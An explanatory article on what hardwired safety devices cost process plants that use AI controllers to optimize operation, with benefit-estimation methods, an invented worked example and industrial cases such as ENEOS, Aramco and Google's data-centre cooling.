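# What hardwired protection costs plants that seek optimization gains from AI control

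## Hardwired protection and what an AI controller changes

Hardwired protection is equipment that uses mechanics or fixed wiring to keep a plant away from a dangerous limit, so that no software can alter what it does. Relief valves, pressure switches and relays are common examples. Refineries, chemical works, power stations and water utilities all use such devices, usually behind several other safeguards. An AI controller sets the plant's valves, speeds or setpoints (the values that a control system tries to hold) using a rule derived from data or simulation. Companies install AI controllers to save energy or raise output, and the most profitable operating point is often close to a limit. Operators keep a margin between the normal operating point and that limit, and a fixed device restricts how small the margin can be.

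Fixed devices were once ordinary, because most plant control wasn't programmable either. In *Security PHA Review for Consequence-Based Cybersecurity*, Marszal and McGlone (2019) describe how the process industries moved almost entirely from electronic and pneumatic control to programmable systems over a few decades. They list the fixed devices that remain as "non-hackable safeguards": relief valves, rupture discs, buckling pins, check valves, mechanical overspeed trips and a few kinds of relay.

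### The layers of a process plant

In a vessel that holds gas under pressure, the innermost layer of protection is ordinary control. A sensor measures the pressure, and a controller compares the reading with the setpoint and moves a valve to reduce the difference, or error. Lampe and Gold (2025), in *Integrating Cyber-Informed Engineering into Process Automation*, call this the control loop. The controller usually uses proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which computes the valve movement from the present error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. In a modern plant the controller runs in software, which anyone with an engineer's access can change from a keyboard.

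In *Control systems*, an older guidance page, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) says this layer exists mainly for economic reasons. HSE also does not allow a plant to claim that the layer will fail dangerously less than once per 100,000 hours, or about once every eleven years.

Next, the alarm system compares a measurement with a threshold and alerts the operator, who must then act, when the reading crosses it. Software holds the thresholds and can suppress the alarm. HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the right action one time in ten, and allows a figure of one in a hundred only where the company has taken exceptional care over alarms and training. Each figure is a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a protection does not act when the plant needs it.

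If the operator does not bring the pressure down, a protective device should start an automatic shutdown, called a trip. In a programmable trip, the logic runs in software, usually on a separate safety controller with its own pressure sensors and shutoff valves. The trip stops the feed or the heat when the pressure passes a preset value. Software can change the trip, though a well-run plant has procedures to control such changes. Wyman (2017), in *Consider the consequences*, notes that less hazardous plants usually have no such system, and that where one exists, it often shares some network access with ordinary control.

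A hardwired trip does the same job without a program. Inside a typical pressure switch, a diaphragm or piston pushes against a spring. At the chosen pressure it moves far enough to open an electrical contact, the circuit loses power, and a pump stops or a feed valve springs shut. A technician can change the setting only at the switch itself, with a tool. HSE favours circuits that shut the plant down when they lose power, so that a broken wire also leads to a safe state. The drawback is that a fault in the protection can shut down a plant that was in no danger, which is called a false trip.

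The outermost protective device on the vessel itself is the relief valve. A spring holds a disc against an opening, and when the gas pushes harder than the spring, the valve opens and vents. Technicians adjust the spring so that the valve opens at a chosen pressure, called the set pressure, which equals the spring's force divided by the disc's area. A spring that presses with 2,000 newtons on a disc of 10 square centimetres opens at 20 bar. A rupture disc also relieves pressure, but it does so by bursting, so it works only once. In both devices, the same metal parts sense the pressure and release it, so there is nothing for software to change. Beyond these devices, dikes, containment structures and emergency crews only limit the harm after a release.

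Engineers estimate how often a hazard gets past every layer by multiplying the failure rate of ordinary control by the probability that each later layer fails. If ordinary control fails dangerously once in eleven years and the operator misses one demand in ten, the pressure gets past both about once in 110 years. This calculation holds only if the layers fail independently. Wyman worries that a single attack could defeat control, alarms and programmable trips together, because all three are digital. Relief valves and breakers act the same way whatever caused the problem.

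Hardwiring prevents software from overriding a protection, but people can still disable it. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2019) described an accident at a plant whose process material solidified if it stopped moving. Operators had put the pressure control in manual and the high-pressure interlock was in bypass. Staff had also disabled the relief valves, which had leaked after earlier openings. Staff at the site routinely defeated safeguards to maintain production, and the accident caused tens of millions of dollars in damage.

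### What the AI controller replaces

An AI controller goes into the innermost layer, where it can either write setpoints for the existing PID loop to reach or replace the loop and set the valve positions itself.

ENEOS Materials, a Japanese rubber maker, chose to let an AI control valves directly. Operators of a distillation column that purifies butadiene at Yokkaichi used to adjust two valves by hand about every fifteen minutes to hold the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. According to *"A world's first" is now routine*, an account by the AI's supplier, Yokogawa, the plant had tried and failed to automate those valves with its existing controllers. Yokogawa trained a controller on a simulator of the column by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. For six months operators reviewed the AI's suggestions and typed in the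 ones they accepted, and in January 2022 the AI began controlling the valves directly.

Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, Yokogawa-sponsored coverage, reports about 40% lower steam use and more than four years of routine operation. ENEOS kept the PID loops that already worked. It put rule-based limits around the AI's output, left the alarms, interlocks and other safety systems active, and gave operators a way to stop the AI and return to conventional control.

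Both accounts come from parties with an interest in the result. The 40% figure also compares the AI with hand adjustment, so it is little evidence of how much a learned controller would improve on a conventional one. But the case shows that a plant can make a large saving with AI without changing its protection. The saving came from steadier operation and better use of waste heat, and neither account mentions a safety limit that restricted it.

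Plants already use optimizing software. The established kind is called advanced process control, and its best-known form is model predictive control. To build the model, engineers nudge each input of the plant, record how the outputs respond, and fit equations to the responses. At every step the computer uses those equations to predict the plant's near-term behavior, then picks the moves that best meet the plant's targets without breaking any limit the engineers have written in. An engineer can open the model and read how far the pressure should rise when a given valve closes by one percent.

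A learned controller gets its rule from training, so there may be no such line to read. Engineers impose a limit as a penalty during training or as a clamp around the output, like the one at ENEOS. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight partner agencies, makes much the same distinction. Traditional statistical models assume linear or nearly linear relationships. Machine learning can handle more complicated ones, but its decisions are harder to explain, and it can lose accuracy when the plant moves away from the conditions in the training data. In *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, Koelemij (2026), who has more than 45 years of experience in process automation, calls conventional control logic "bounded, engineered, and relatively transparent".

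A model predictive controller with a bad model can also drive a vessel to the wrong pressure, and a careful engineer would not use it in place of a relief valve either. The practical difference is that an engineer can establish more about it in advance by inspection than about an AI controller. During the first 35 days at Yokkaichi, operators phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. Some of the saving presumably came from those moves, but they also make it harder for an operator to tell a good action from a wrong one.

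CISA advises caution with AI that acts directly on control, since problems can escalate before operators become aware of them, and warns that operators may lose the skill of running the plant by hand. If so, HSE's figure of one missed demand in ten for the alarm layer may be too optimistic for a plant where AI has done the routine work for years. CISA does not quantify this effect. The agencies say more firmly that large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions.

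### Why engineers want a layer that software cannot reach

The most systematic argument for such a layer comes from work on sabotage. Idaho National Laboratory, a research centre of the US Department of Energy, started from a pessimistic premise: no digital separation between a plant and its attackers lasts, and an advanced attacker who singles out a company will get in. The laboratory's method, consequence-driven cyber-informed engineering, therefore begins with the worst outcome and works backwards. Freeman, Johnson and St. Michel (2020), in *CCE Phase 1*, set out its four phases:

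1. Consequence prioritization: the team lists the events that would be catastrophic for the organization and ranks them.
2. System-of-systems analysis: the team maps the equipment and processes behind each event and looks for places where the plant relies on something that nobody has verified.
3. Consequence-based targeting: the team works out what an attacker would need in order to bring the event about.
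4. Mitigations and protections: engineers change the plant so that digital means can no longer produce the physical effect or, where they cannot, make an attempt easier to detect and harder to complete.

The ranking is based on impact. Freeman and colleagues have the team assume that the attacker already has every credential and understands the process, which removes most of the usual debate about how likely an attack is.

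Miller and Freeman (2020), in *CCE Phase 4*, use the word "protection" only for a change that makes it impossible for a digital attacker to cause the outcome. In their example, a programmable controller runs a storage tank's pump, and the catastrophe would be an overflow. A separate float switch physically disconnects the pump from its power supply when the level gets too high. No command to the controller can then overfill the tank unless the float switch fails, and like any device, it has some probability of failure on demand.

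The float switch cuts the power whether a saboteur, a software bug or a badly trained AI controller caused the level to rise, so the argument about attackers also applies to AI. Koelemij draws from this the general rule that an autonomous system may optimize but should never also provide the protection, and should have no authority over trip settings or shutdown logic.

An AI controller that makes mistakes differs from a saboteur with stolen passwords, because its mistakes will usually leave the alarms and the programmable trip working. If those layers really are separate, a hardwired device adds less safety than the laboratory's assumptions imply. The device adds more when the layers share sensors or a network, because one fault can then disable more than one of them.

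A ranking by impact also leaves out the cost of removing an outcome. Miller and Freeman ask for a thorough cost-benefit analysis before any change, including the burden of installing and maintaining it. Wyman acknowledges that non-digital interlocks can cost more to install and are harder to modify. Lampe and Gold add that physical controls scale poorly because engineers tend to design each one for a specific situation. In their account, a physical mechanism can replace the digital logic, back it up, or enforce a boundary around it. Pressure switches and relief valves enforce boundaries. An AI controller can operate freely well inside the boundary, so most of the running cost arises near the edge. A company that finds this cost too high may turn to software limits, which can adjust to changing conditions but which other software can undo.

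### The four costs, and an invented plant

Lost throughput is the product that a plant does not make because a device holds it below the point where it could otherwise run. The device causes this loss only if it enforces the binding limit, the one that stops the plant from earning more at that moment. If the cooling system runs out of capacity first, the pressure switch does not reduce output.

A fixed device acts at one value, with some error, whatever the weather or feedstock that day, so operators stay further from that value than they would with perfect knowledge. This wider margin is a cost, but much of it also appears as lost throughput, so an assessor has to take care not to count it twice. False trips stop production and require a restart. Retrofitting new protection to an existing plant adds the cost of equipment, engineering hours and often a shutdown.

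An invented plant makes the sums concrete. It has one pressure vessel, and every figure in the table is made up.

| Invented plant | Figure |
|---|---|
| Pressure rating of the vessel | 20.0 bar |
| Set pressure of the spring-loaded relief valve | 20.0 bar |
| Hardwired pressure switch trips the plant at | 18.0 bar |
| Normal pressure, average | 17.0 bar |
| Normal pressure, standard deviation | 0.20 bar |
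| Earnings from each extra bar of average pressure | $2 million a year |
| Cost of each trip | $1 million |

The standard deviation measures how far the pressure usually is from its average. If the swings follow a bell curve, about two thirds of readings fall between 16.8 and 17.2 bar. The switch is set five standard deviations above the average, so ordinary swings almost never reach it. Nearly all trips at this setting come from upsets or from faults in the switch and its wiring.

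A real plant would rarely earn the same sum from every extra bar, but a flat rate keeps the arithmetic simple. The 1.0 bar between the average and the switch is worth $2 million a year in theory, and the 3.0 bar up to the vessel's rating is worth $6 million. No controller could capture all of it, because a pressure that swings needs some room. Each extra trip per year also cancels the earnings from half a bar.

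## Estimating what a plant earns by running closer to a limit

When a controller reduces the swings in a pressure, operators can keep the average closer to the limit, and the plant earns more. Engineers used this reasoning to justify better controllers long before AI. They can calculate the gain by hand, and most errors come from the inputs.

### The standard calculation

Muske and Finegan, in *Analysis of a Class of Statistical Techniques for Estimating the Economic Benefit*, describe how oil and petrochemical companies usually make the estimate:

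1. Engineers record the limited variable during a period of normal operation and compute its average and standard deviation.
2. They estimate what the standard deviation will be under the better controller.
3. They move the average toward the limit until the variable would cross it as often as before.
4. They use a model of the process to work out what the new average yields in product or saves in energy, and put a price on it.

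If the swings follow a bell curve, the chance of a reading beyond the limit depends only on how many standard deviations separate the average from the limit. Call that number k. Keeping k the same keeps the chance the same, so:

average = limit − k × standard deviation

gain = k × reduction in standard deviation × value per unit

In the invented plant, the pressure switch is set five standard deviations above the average, so k is 5. Suppose an AI controller reduces the standard deviation from 0.20 to 0.12 bar. The average can then rise to 18.0 − 5 × 0.12 = 17.4 bar. At $2 million a year per bar, the extra 0.4 bar earns $0.8 million a year.

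The switch and the relief valve keep their settings, so a company can't count this $0.8 million as a cost of hardwired protection or a reason to remove it. Any case against the devices has to be based on the distance still left to the limit after the controller has moved the plant closer to it.

The second step involves the most guesswork. The usual assumption is a 50% cut, but Muske and Finegan found that some engineers apply it to the standard deviation and others to the variance, which is the standard deviation squared. Halving the variance lowers the standard deviation by only 29%. They also cite a claim of a 90% reduction in standard deviation. For the invented plant, the choice changes the answer by a factor of three:

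| Assumed improvement (all figures invented) | New standard deviation | New average | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance falls by 50% | 0.14 bar | 17.3 bar | $0.6 million |
| Standard deviation falls by 40% | 0.12 bar | 17.4 bar | $0.8 million |
| Standard deviation falls by 50% | 0.10 bar | 17.5 bar | $1.0 million |
| Standard deviation falls by 90% | 0.02 bar | 17.9 bar | $1.8 million |

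Russ Rhinehart, a chemical engineer with long experience in industry and teaching, questions the halving rule in Control Global's *Economic value of better control* (2026), writing that each advance in control may halve the variation, "or may not".

### A better operating point inside the same margin

A controller can also raise profit without running the plant closer to a limit. The most profitable combination of flows, temperatures and pressures changes with prices and feedstock, so software that keeps recalculating it can make the plant more profitable than fixed targets would. In an overview first published in 2011, Craig, Aldrich and colleagues (2019) wrote that a significant economic effect usually requires control that optimizes the setpoints of the basic loops.

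Lew Gordon, an engineer at the automation supplier Invensys, gives the example of an imaginary reactor in Control Engineering's *Profitable Process Control*. Holding the reactor closer to its specifications earns about $0.93 million a year, and an optimizer that then picks a better operating point adds $40 million. The comparison overstates the optimizer's contribution, because almost all of the $40 million comes from raising production from 100 to 185 gallons a minute. Profit per gallon rises by only about 2%. An operator with enough feed, energy and customers could have gained most of the $40 million by turning up the flow.

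In *Assessment of Economic Performance of Model Predictive Control Through Variance/Constraint Tuning*, Xu, Huang and Tamayo distinguished the gain from reducing variation from the gain from moving averages closer to their limits. They studied a working hydrotreater, a unit that removes sulphur and nitrogen from gas oil, and calculated its ideal gain with no variation and averages free to sit right on their limits. Moving the averages without reducing the variation would have captured only 6.7% of that gain. The unit already ran under model predictive control, which had presumably captured the easiest gains.

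In *LQG benchmarking for Economic Control Performance*, Zhao, Su and colleagues simulated a loop with a simpler controller and estimated that moving the operating point alone would capture 29% of the ideal gain. Reducing the variation as well raised the estimate to 64%, and the improved controller achieved 59% in simulation. They also warn against aiming for the smallest mathematically possible variance, because a controller that reached it would move the valves too violently for most real plants. Xu and colleagues used that target to calculate that 95% of the hydrotreater's ideal gain was theoretically available, so their figure is an upper limit rather than a forecast of what the plant would gain.

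Sometimes a plant can move to a better operating point without a new controller. According to Control Global's *Extending Process Control Benefits Analysis Tips*, operators often add their own margin after an incident, or because nobody has told them how much it costs, and removing that margin may be worth more than reducing the swings. If operators had kept the invented plant at 16.8 bar out of habit, going back to 17.0 bar would earn $0.4 million a year with the old controller. The team behind an AI project that moved the plant from 16.8 to 17.4 bar would probably claim $1.2 million a year, although a third of that gain didn't require AI.

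### Where the estimate can go wrong

Muske and Finegan tested the calculation on a real distillation column that concentrates ethanol. The product had to be at least 74% ethanol by weight, and the column recovered less ethanol when operators kept the product purer than that. Under the old control, purity averaged 79.82%, with a standard deviation of 2.495 percentage points. Better control cut the standard deviation to 0.263 points and the average to 74.54%, while the share of samples below the limit barely changed, from 4.2% to 4.3%.

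Muske and Finegan used the standard deviation they had measured after the improvement in the standard calculation. The predicted average of 74.62% looks accurate, but it does not test the guess in step two. With the usual assumption of a 50% cut in standard deviation, the same formula predicts an average of 76.9%, a shift little more than half as large as the column's actual shift.

The ethanol readings also didn't follow a bell curve, and the old data had two peaks. A bell curve with the same average and spread as the old data would have put about 1% of the samples below the limit, a quarter of the true share. For the improved control, it would have put about 2% below the limit, roughly half the true share. Muske and Finegan think the prediction came out well because of how the two distributions happened to interact, and they don't expect this in general.

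An error of this size is tolerable when crossing the limit means some weak ethanol, but it matters more when crossing it causes a trip. At k = 5, a bell curve puts about one reading in 3.5 million above the switch setting, and no ordinary operating record is long enough to confirm that figure. The calculation therefore depends on a part of the curve that nobody has measured. Rhinehart recommends using a simulation instead. Engineers tune it until it reproduces the plant's present variation, then swap in the new controller and count how often the variable crosses the limit. This removes the need for a bell curve, but the number of rare crossings still depends on which disturbances the engineers included.

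When the limit is a trip, the most serious omission from an estimate is the cost of upsets. Udugama, Taube and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Methodology for Comprehensive Economic Assessment of Process Control Structures*, studied a methanol column whose product may contain at most 10 parts per million of ethanol. Operators kept it at 5.5. A new control scheme would run at 8 and recover 99.5% of the methanol instead of 98%, which was worth almost $4 million a year in routine operation. But the column's steam supply sometimes drops without warning, and the new scheme does not prevent this. They estimated that a drop would threaten the specification four or five times a year at 8 parts per million, up from twice a year at 5.5, and operators would have about 10 minutes to react instead of 20 to 25. The extra upsets would cost about $0.6 million a year. Adding a backup controller that cuts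 the feed when steam runs short would bring the cost of upsets below its original level.

The same thing can happen in the invented plant. Under the old average pressure, an upset that raised the pressure 0.8 bar above average peaked 0.2 bar below the switch's trip point. With the average at 17.4 bar, the same upset trips the plant. The formula keeps the chance of crossing the trip point constant only for ordinary swings. A single extra trip a year would cost $1 million, more than the $0.8 million gain.

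The value of each extra bar may not be constant either. In *Risky Business*, Latour describes profit as rising toward the limit and then falling, often abruptly. He argues that the standard calculation wrongly assumes the starting and new averages are both the best possible, and that it ignores the gain from smaller swings around an unchanged average. In his example, a refiner controls a property of gas oil that has a limit, and perfect control would earn 100. With the original swings, the best possible average earns 86.0. Halving the standard deviation without moving the average raises this to about 93.0, and then moving the average adds only another 1.5.

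Latour sells this approach through a company named after it, but the criticism is fair. The point about smaller swings matters little for the invented plant. At five standard deviations, ordinary swings hardly ever reach the cliff, and on a straight slope the high hours make up for the low ones. The other two points apply in full. The calculation doesn't show that k = 5 was the right choice, which depends on what a trip costs compared with what a bar earns.

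The low end of the pressure swings can matter too. In Control Global's *Justify improved control via process economics* (2025), Rhinehart describes a distillation column that floods with liquid if too much vapour rises through it. It floods more easily at low pressure, so the lowest pressure determines how much vapour it can safely carry. Smaller swings let operators raise the average pressure toward the equipment limit, and they also raise the lowest pressure from about 33.5 to 36. Rhinehart puts the resulting increase in vapour flow at about 25%. If flow simply rose with the square root of pressure, the increase would be less than 4%, so the example explains the effect better than it predicts its size. A price per bar of average pressure, like the invented plant's, would miss this effect.

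The new controller may also perform worse at the new average than at the old one. Gordon notes that control is typically harder near a constraint, because the process can react more strongly there and valves may have less room to move. If the standard deviation at 17.4 bar were 0.15 instead of 0.12, the hypothetical plant would have to lower its average to 17.25 bar and would earn $0.5 million.

Finally, a poor baseline exaggerates the gain from a new controller. The ethanol column's operators had been adjusting its composition by hand, and its old pressure controller was badly tuned, which helps explain the 89% fall in standard deviation. The steam saving at Yokkaichi was also measured against a poor baseline. Setpoint changes during the baseline period also inflate the measured spread, because the variable is being moved on purpose. In a fair test, the plant would tune the existing controller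 first and then measure how much the AI adds.

### What happened after installation

Many of the published figures are forecasts or come from vendors. Craig and colleagues report that one major vendor's customers gained 3–5% in throughput and saved 3–5% in fuel. *Benefits from process control* (Marlin, Perkins and colleagues, 1991) describes a study in which more than 40 professionals identified the benefits they expected from upgrades at seven industrial sites, which came to 1.4–6% of operating costs. These figures were not measured after the upgrades.

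In *Grinding Mill Circuits*, Wei and Craig surveyed 68 people who work with ore-crushing mills. Before a project, 86% estimated the benefit from experience with similar projects and 78% from variance. Afterwards, 89% checked it by switching back and forth between the old and new controllers, which is a good test because both then face much the same ore and equipment. Even so, fewer than half of the respondents were satisfied with their economic analysis methods. They also drew the relationship between a variable and profit in several different shapes, which is a problem for estimates that assume a straight line.

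Other companies often started projects without a formal economic analysis because everyone accepted that the technology paid, according to *Advanced Process Control* (2012) by Hawkins and Hackney, two engineers from the chemical maker LyondellBasell. Closer measurement of plant performance later raised doubts about those benefits.

Gains also shrink over time. In *Best practices improve control system performance* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2006), David Shook wrote that model predictive controllers and optimizers commonly delivered only half their original value within three years. By his account, 25% failed within months and another 40% within about three years, mostly for lack of support. Another 25% kept working at a reduced benefit, and 10% improved. Models stopped matching the plant, instruments deteriorated, and operators narrowed the controller's limits or switched it off when they didn't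 understand its moves. Market changes also reduced the gains, since a controller built to maximize output may perform poorly once the company wants to minimize cost.

Shook was chief technical officer of Matrikon, which sold monitoring software, and the failure rates are hard to reconcile with two surveys in the same article that found controllers running 77% and 86% of the time. Those surveys may have left out controllers that plants had already abandoned. Control Global's *Plan ahead for APC maintenance* (2020) reports that about 65% of projects without regular maintenance are switched off by the third year. This is probably not independent confirmation, because it cites Shook's article among its sources and 65% is the sum of his 25% and 40%. The 2020 article also says that companies usually leave the decline out of their profit calculations, although the projects still look attractive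 with it included.

Shook's article also shows why the source of the gain is hard to identify. Before installing an advanced controller, engineers usually repair valves, calibrate instruments and retune the basic loops. A before-and-after comparison includes the gains from that work in the new controller's estimated benefit. Switching between the old and new controllers avoids this problem if both run on the repaired equipment.

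These records cover conventional advanced control, and an AI controller's gains could last better or worse. An AI controller is not obviously immune to drift, since CISA warns about plants moving away from the conditions the AI was trained on. If the invented plant's gain fell steadily from $0.8 million a year to $0.4 million over three years, the company would collect about $1.8 million in total instead of $2.4 million.

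As soon as the controller is switched off, the standard deviation goes back to 0.20 bar, so operators have to bring the average back down to 17.0. If they leave it at 17.4, the switch is only three standard deviations away, and ordinary swings will start to trip the plant.

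## Checking which limit holds the plant back

The invented plant gains $0.8 million a year only if the pressure switch is the binding limit. Suppose instead that the compressor feeding the vessel reaches full power at an average pressure of 17.2 bar (another invented figure). The AI controller could then raise the average by only 0.2 bar, worth $0.4 million a year, and moving the switch from 18.0 to 19.0 bar would add nothing. The switch would not limit throughput, though the company would still pay for testing it and for any false trips.

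The shadow price of a limit is the extra profit a company would earn if that limit moved by one unit. The switch has a shadow price of $2 million a year per bar while it holds the plant back, and zero while the compressor does. This price applies only until the plant reaches its next limit. If the compressor reached full power at 17.6 bar, the switch would hold the plant back first, at an average of 17.4 bar. Raising the switch's setting by one bar would then earn $0.4 million a year rather than $2 million, because the compressor would stop the increase after 0.2 bar.

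The limit that holds the plant back can change with the weather, the feedstock or the order book. If the switch is that limit for 3,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, an extra bar of room is worth at most about $0.7 million. An assessor who multiplies the whole distance to the trip point by a full year's earnings will usually overstate what the device costs.

### Finding the limit in plant records

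Most plants store years of readings, setpoints, valve positions and alarms. Engineers can start by setting aside the hours when the plant had too little feed or too few orders, since no limit inside the plant was holding it back then. In the remaining hours, different limits leave different traces:

| What holds the plant back | What the records show |
|---|---|
| Product quality | Samples stay just inside the specification, and operators back off when one comes close |
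| Equipment capacity | A valve stays fully open or a motor runs at full load, and the variable it controls drifts away from its setpoint |
| Operators' caution | The setpoint differs between shifts, or fell after an incident and never went back up |
| A protective setting | No other limit is near, and the average is just far enough from the setting for ordinary swings to stay clear of it |

Energy is a cost rather than a limit. A plant that already makes everything it can sell earns more by using less energy, and this may move it further from the conditions that trigger its protective devices. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) gives an example from a factory's compressed-air system. On recorded plant data, an AI controller used about 4% less energy than the installed controller by holding a lower average pressure,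 further from the system's upper limit of 8 bar. The lowest pressure at which the factory's tools still work presumably limits the savings in such a system, so a relief valve at the top of the range doesn't reduce them.

A protective setting is the hardest limit to recognise. A plant can run for weeks with a valve fully open, but it can't run at its trip pressure, so the records show only a gap below that pressure. Operators' caution also leaves a gap. To separate the two, engineers can calculate how much room the ordinary pressure swings need. In the invented plant, that is 1.0 bar with the old controller. If the average pressure were 16.8 bar, which is 1.2 bar below the trip pressure, the switch would explain 1.0 bar of the gap and caution the other 0.2.

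Comparing shifts is another check. Control Global notes that changes in operating point often coincide with a shift change, when the new crew sets its own preferred value. If one crew has run at 17.0 bar for months without extra trips while another prefers 16.8, the extra 0.2 bar the second crew keeps from the limit is probably habit.

Faulty measurements can also hide how close a plant is to a limit. According to Control Global, thermocouples and pH electrodes drift, and operators learn by experience which setpoint makes up for the error, then have to start again when someone replaces the sensor. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in a plant that chills water for air conditioning. The water supply had an upper limit of 45°F (about 7°C), but the sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the one on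 the supply pipe. A chiller set to 45°F therefore delivered water at 43°F, which used more energy than necessary. The AI controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the supply to its actual limit, though an engineer could have recovered the same 2°F by recalibrating a sensor.

Records are less useful for a limit the plant has never come near. In that case, engineers can raise the setpoint in small steps, with all protection in service, and see which limit the plant reaches first.

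### Savings at chemical and gas plants

In 2025 the Saudi oil company Aramco started using several AI controllers for acid gas removal at its Fadhili gas plant. The process washes hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of natural gas with an amine solution, then heats the solution with steam so that it can absorb more. Yokogawa supplied the controllers, trained them on a simulator and introduced them in three phases. According to the companies' own figures, published in Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents*, the unit used 10–15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power.

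The companies described these as initial results, with a detailed evaluation still under way, and did not state the baseline or how long they measured. Circulating less amine generally removes less acid gas, so the limit the unit approaches is probably the amount of acid gas allowed in the product. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant* reports that the existing safety and interlock functions "remained fully intact". Neither article mentions a protective device that capped the saving.

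Product quality was more clearly the limit at Evonik Oxeno, part of the German chemical group Evonik. The company uses a lot of steam to separate 1-butene, a chemical raw material, from a mixture of very similar molecules. Its engineers simulated more than a million operating scenarios and trained AI models to reproduce the results in fractions of a second. The software, called COMPAS, is an adviser rather than an AI controller, since it recommends an efficient operating point on a dashboard and the operators decide whether to use it.

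In November 2026 Evonik reported that the first applications had cut steam use per unit of product by about 6% and carbon dioxide emissions by more than 8.8%. The project team expects eventual savings of 9–18%. Evonik did not publish the baseline period or how long the measurement lasted. It said such plants often run with "safety margins" to maintain product quality, and that COMPAS helps operators find the point where quality and energy use balance. A pressure switch has no effect on these margins. Operators made every change, so there is no obvious reason the software would have affected the plant's protective devices, which Evonik did not discuss.

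An AI first controlled the butadiene column at ENEOS Materials for 35 days, according to Yokogawa (2022), and the interlocks stayed in service there too. The AI then ran for most of a year, through temperature changes of about 40°C. A footnote in Yokogawa's (2023) announcement says the 40% steam saving is relative to the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level, so it doesn't show that the column's total steam use fell by 40%.

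The AI keeps the level within about 5% of its target. The plant's staff want to bring that down to about 2%, which they expect to reduce the operators' workload further. They also hope to improve product quality and save more energy. Yokogawa's account mentions no request for a looser interlock, so the remaining gains seem to depend on the controller's accuracy.

More plants will soon be able to try this. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), a Japanese press release, announced that the CENTUM control system would include AI functions as standard from 19 November 2026. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), a machine-written news summary, reports that the AI runs as a block inside the same controller that runs the ordinary PID loops, and that operators monitor it from their usual screens. It also reports that more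 than 30,000 CENTUM systems have been installed since 1975. This version makes AI control easier to install, but the savings figure published with it is the old one from ENEOS.

Honeywell, another supplier of control systems, demonstrated AI agents at Borouge International's petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi in 2026. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) describes a proof of concept with "potential" for a significant increase in efficiency, but we can't tell from a potential gain which limit held the plant back.

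### Google's self-imposed bounds

Google gave up some savings in its data centres for safety, and did so in software. The company first used AI to recommend cooling settings to its operators. *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) reported a cut of up to 40% in cooling energy and showed a typical test day on which efficiency improved when the recommendations were turned on and worsened when they were turned off. Additional neural networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour to keep the recommendations from taking the site beyond its operating constraints.

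Two years later the AI was controlling the cooling directly at several data centres. Gamble and Gao (2018), in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*, describe what happened every five minutes:

1. The AI took readings from thousands of sensors and predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use.
2. It discarded actions in which it had low confidence and any that broke a list of safety constraints written by the operators.
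3. It sent the best remaining action to the data centre, where the local control system checked it against a separate set of constraints.
4. The local system carried out the action if it passed. If the AI violated a safety constraint, control returned to conventional rules.

Energy savings grew from 12% at launch to around 30% after nine months. Gamble and Gao wrote that they had "purposefully constrained" the AI to a narrower operating range for safety and reliability, and acknowledged "a risk/reward trade off" in the savings. They planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

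The bounds Gamble and Gao describe are lists of constraints in programs, which Google's staff could edit. They do not attribute the lost savings to a relief valve, pressure switch or relay. Their case is evidence that caution about AI costs money, but it would be wrong to count the lost savings as a cost of hardwired protection.

Google did not publish how much of the savings it gave up by using the narrower range. The difference between the 40% reported in 2016 and the 30% reported in 2018 is not a reliable estimate, because the 2016 figure is a maximum from tests of recommendations and the 2018 figure is an average across data centres under direct control. The baselines may differ too.

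Both figures also come from the owner. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites a 2018 critique that faulted the 40% claim for lacking peer review and reproducibility. The 30% figure compares the AI with past performance, so it may include the effect of any repairs or upgrades made in the meantime. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's data centres as a confirmed use of reinforcement learning, because no public primary source establishes that the controller used it. This matters less here, since a controller that learned its predictions from plant data is an AI controller whether or not it used reinforcement learning.

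A company can easily blame a hardwired switch for a loss that a software bound causes. Suppose the invented plant's engineers cap the AI's pressure setpoint at 17.3 bar, although the switch would allow an average of 17.4. The cap costs $0.2 million a year, and removing the switch would recover none of it. But if the engineers chose 17.3 because of where the switch trips, they might raise the cap along with the trip point, so changing the switch could recover some of the loss. An assessor therefore has to ask why the engineers chose each software bound.

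### Trials with better comparisons

Luo and colleagues worked for DeepMind, Google and Trane, a building-equipment company, so they had an interest in a good result. But they tested their AI controller more carefully than most owners and vendors do. They ran it for three months at each of two sites, a university's chiller plant and a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Control alternated daily between the AI and a conventional controller. The team discarded data from the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

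The AI used 9% less energy than the conventional controller at one site and 13% less at the other. Trane had tuned the conventional controller beforehand, so it was harder to beat than a neglected one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes the evidence as two field experiments rather than a broad, durable rollout, which is fair, since each trial lasted three months.

These trials also show how to tell from the data which limit holds a plant back. When Luo and colleagues sorted the savings by weather and load, the AI did best on cool days with light loads and worst on hot days with heavy loads. They attributed the weaker results to equipment running close to its maximum capacity, which left the AI with fewer choices. A company that saw this pattern would gain more from another chiller than from looser protection.

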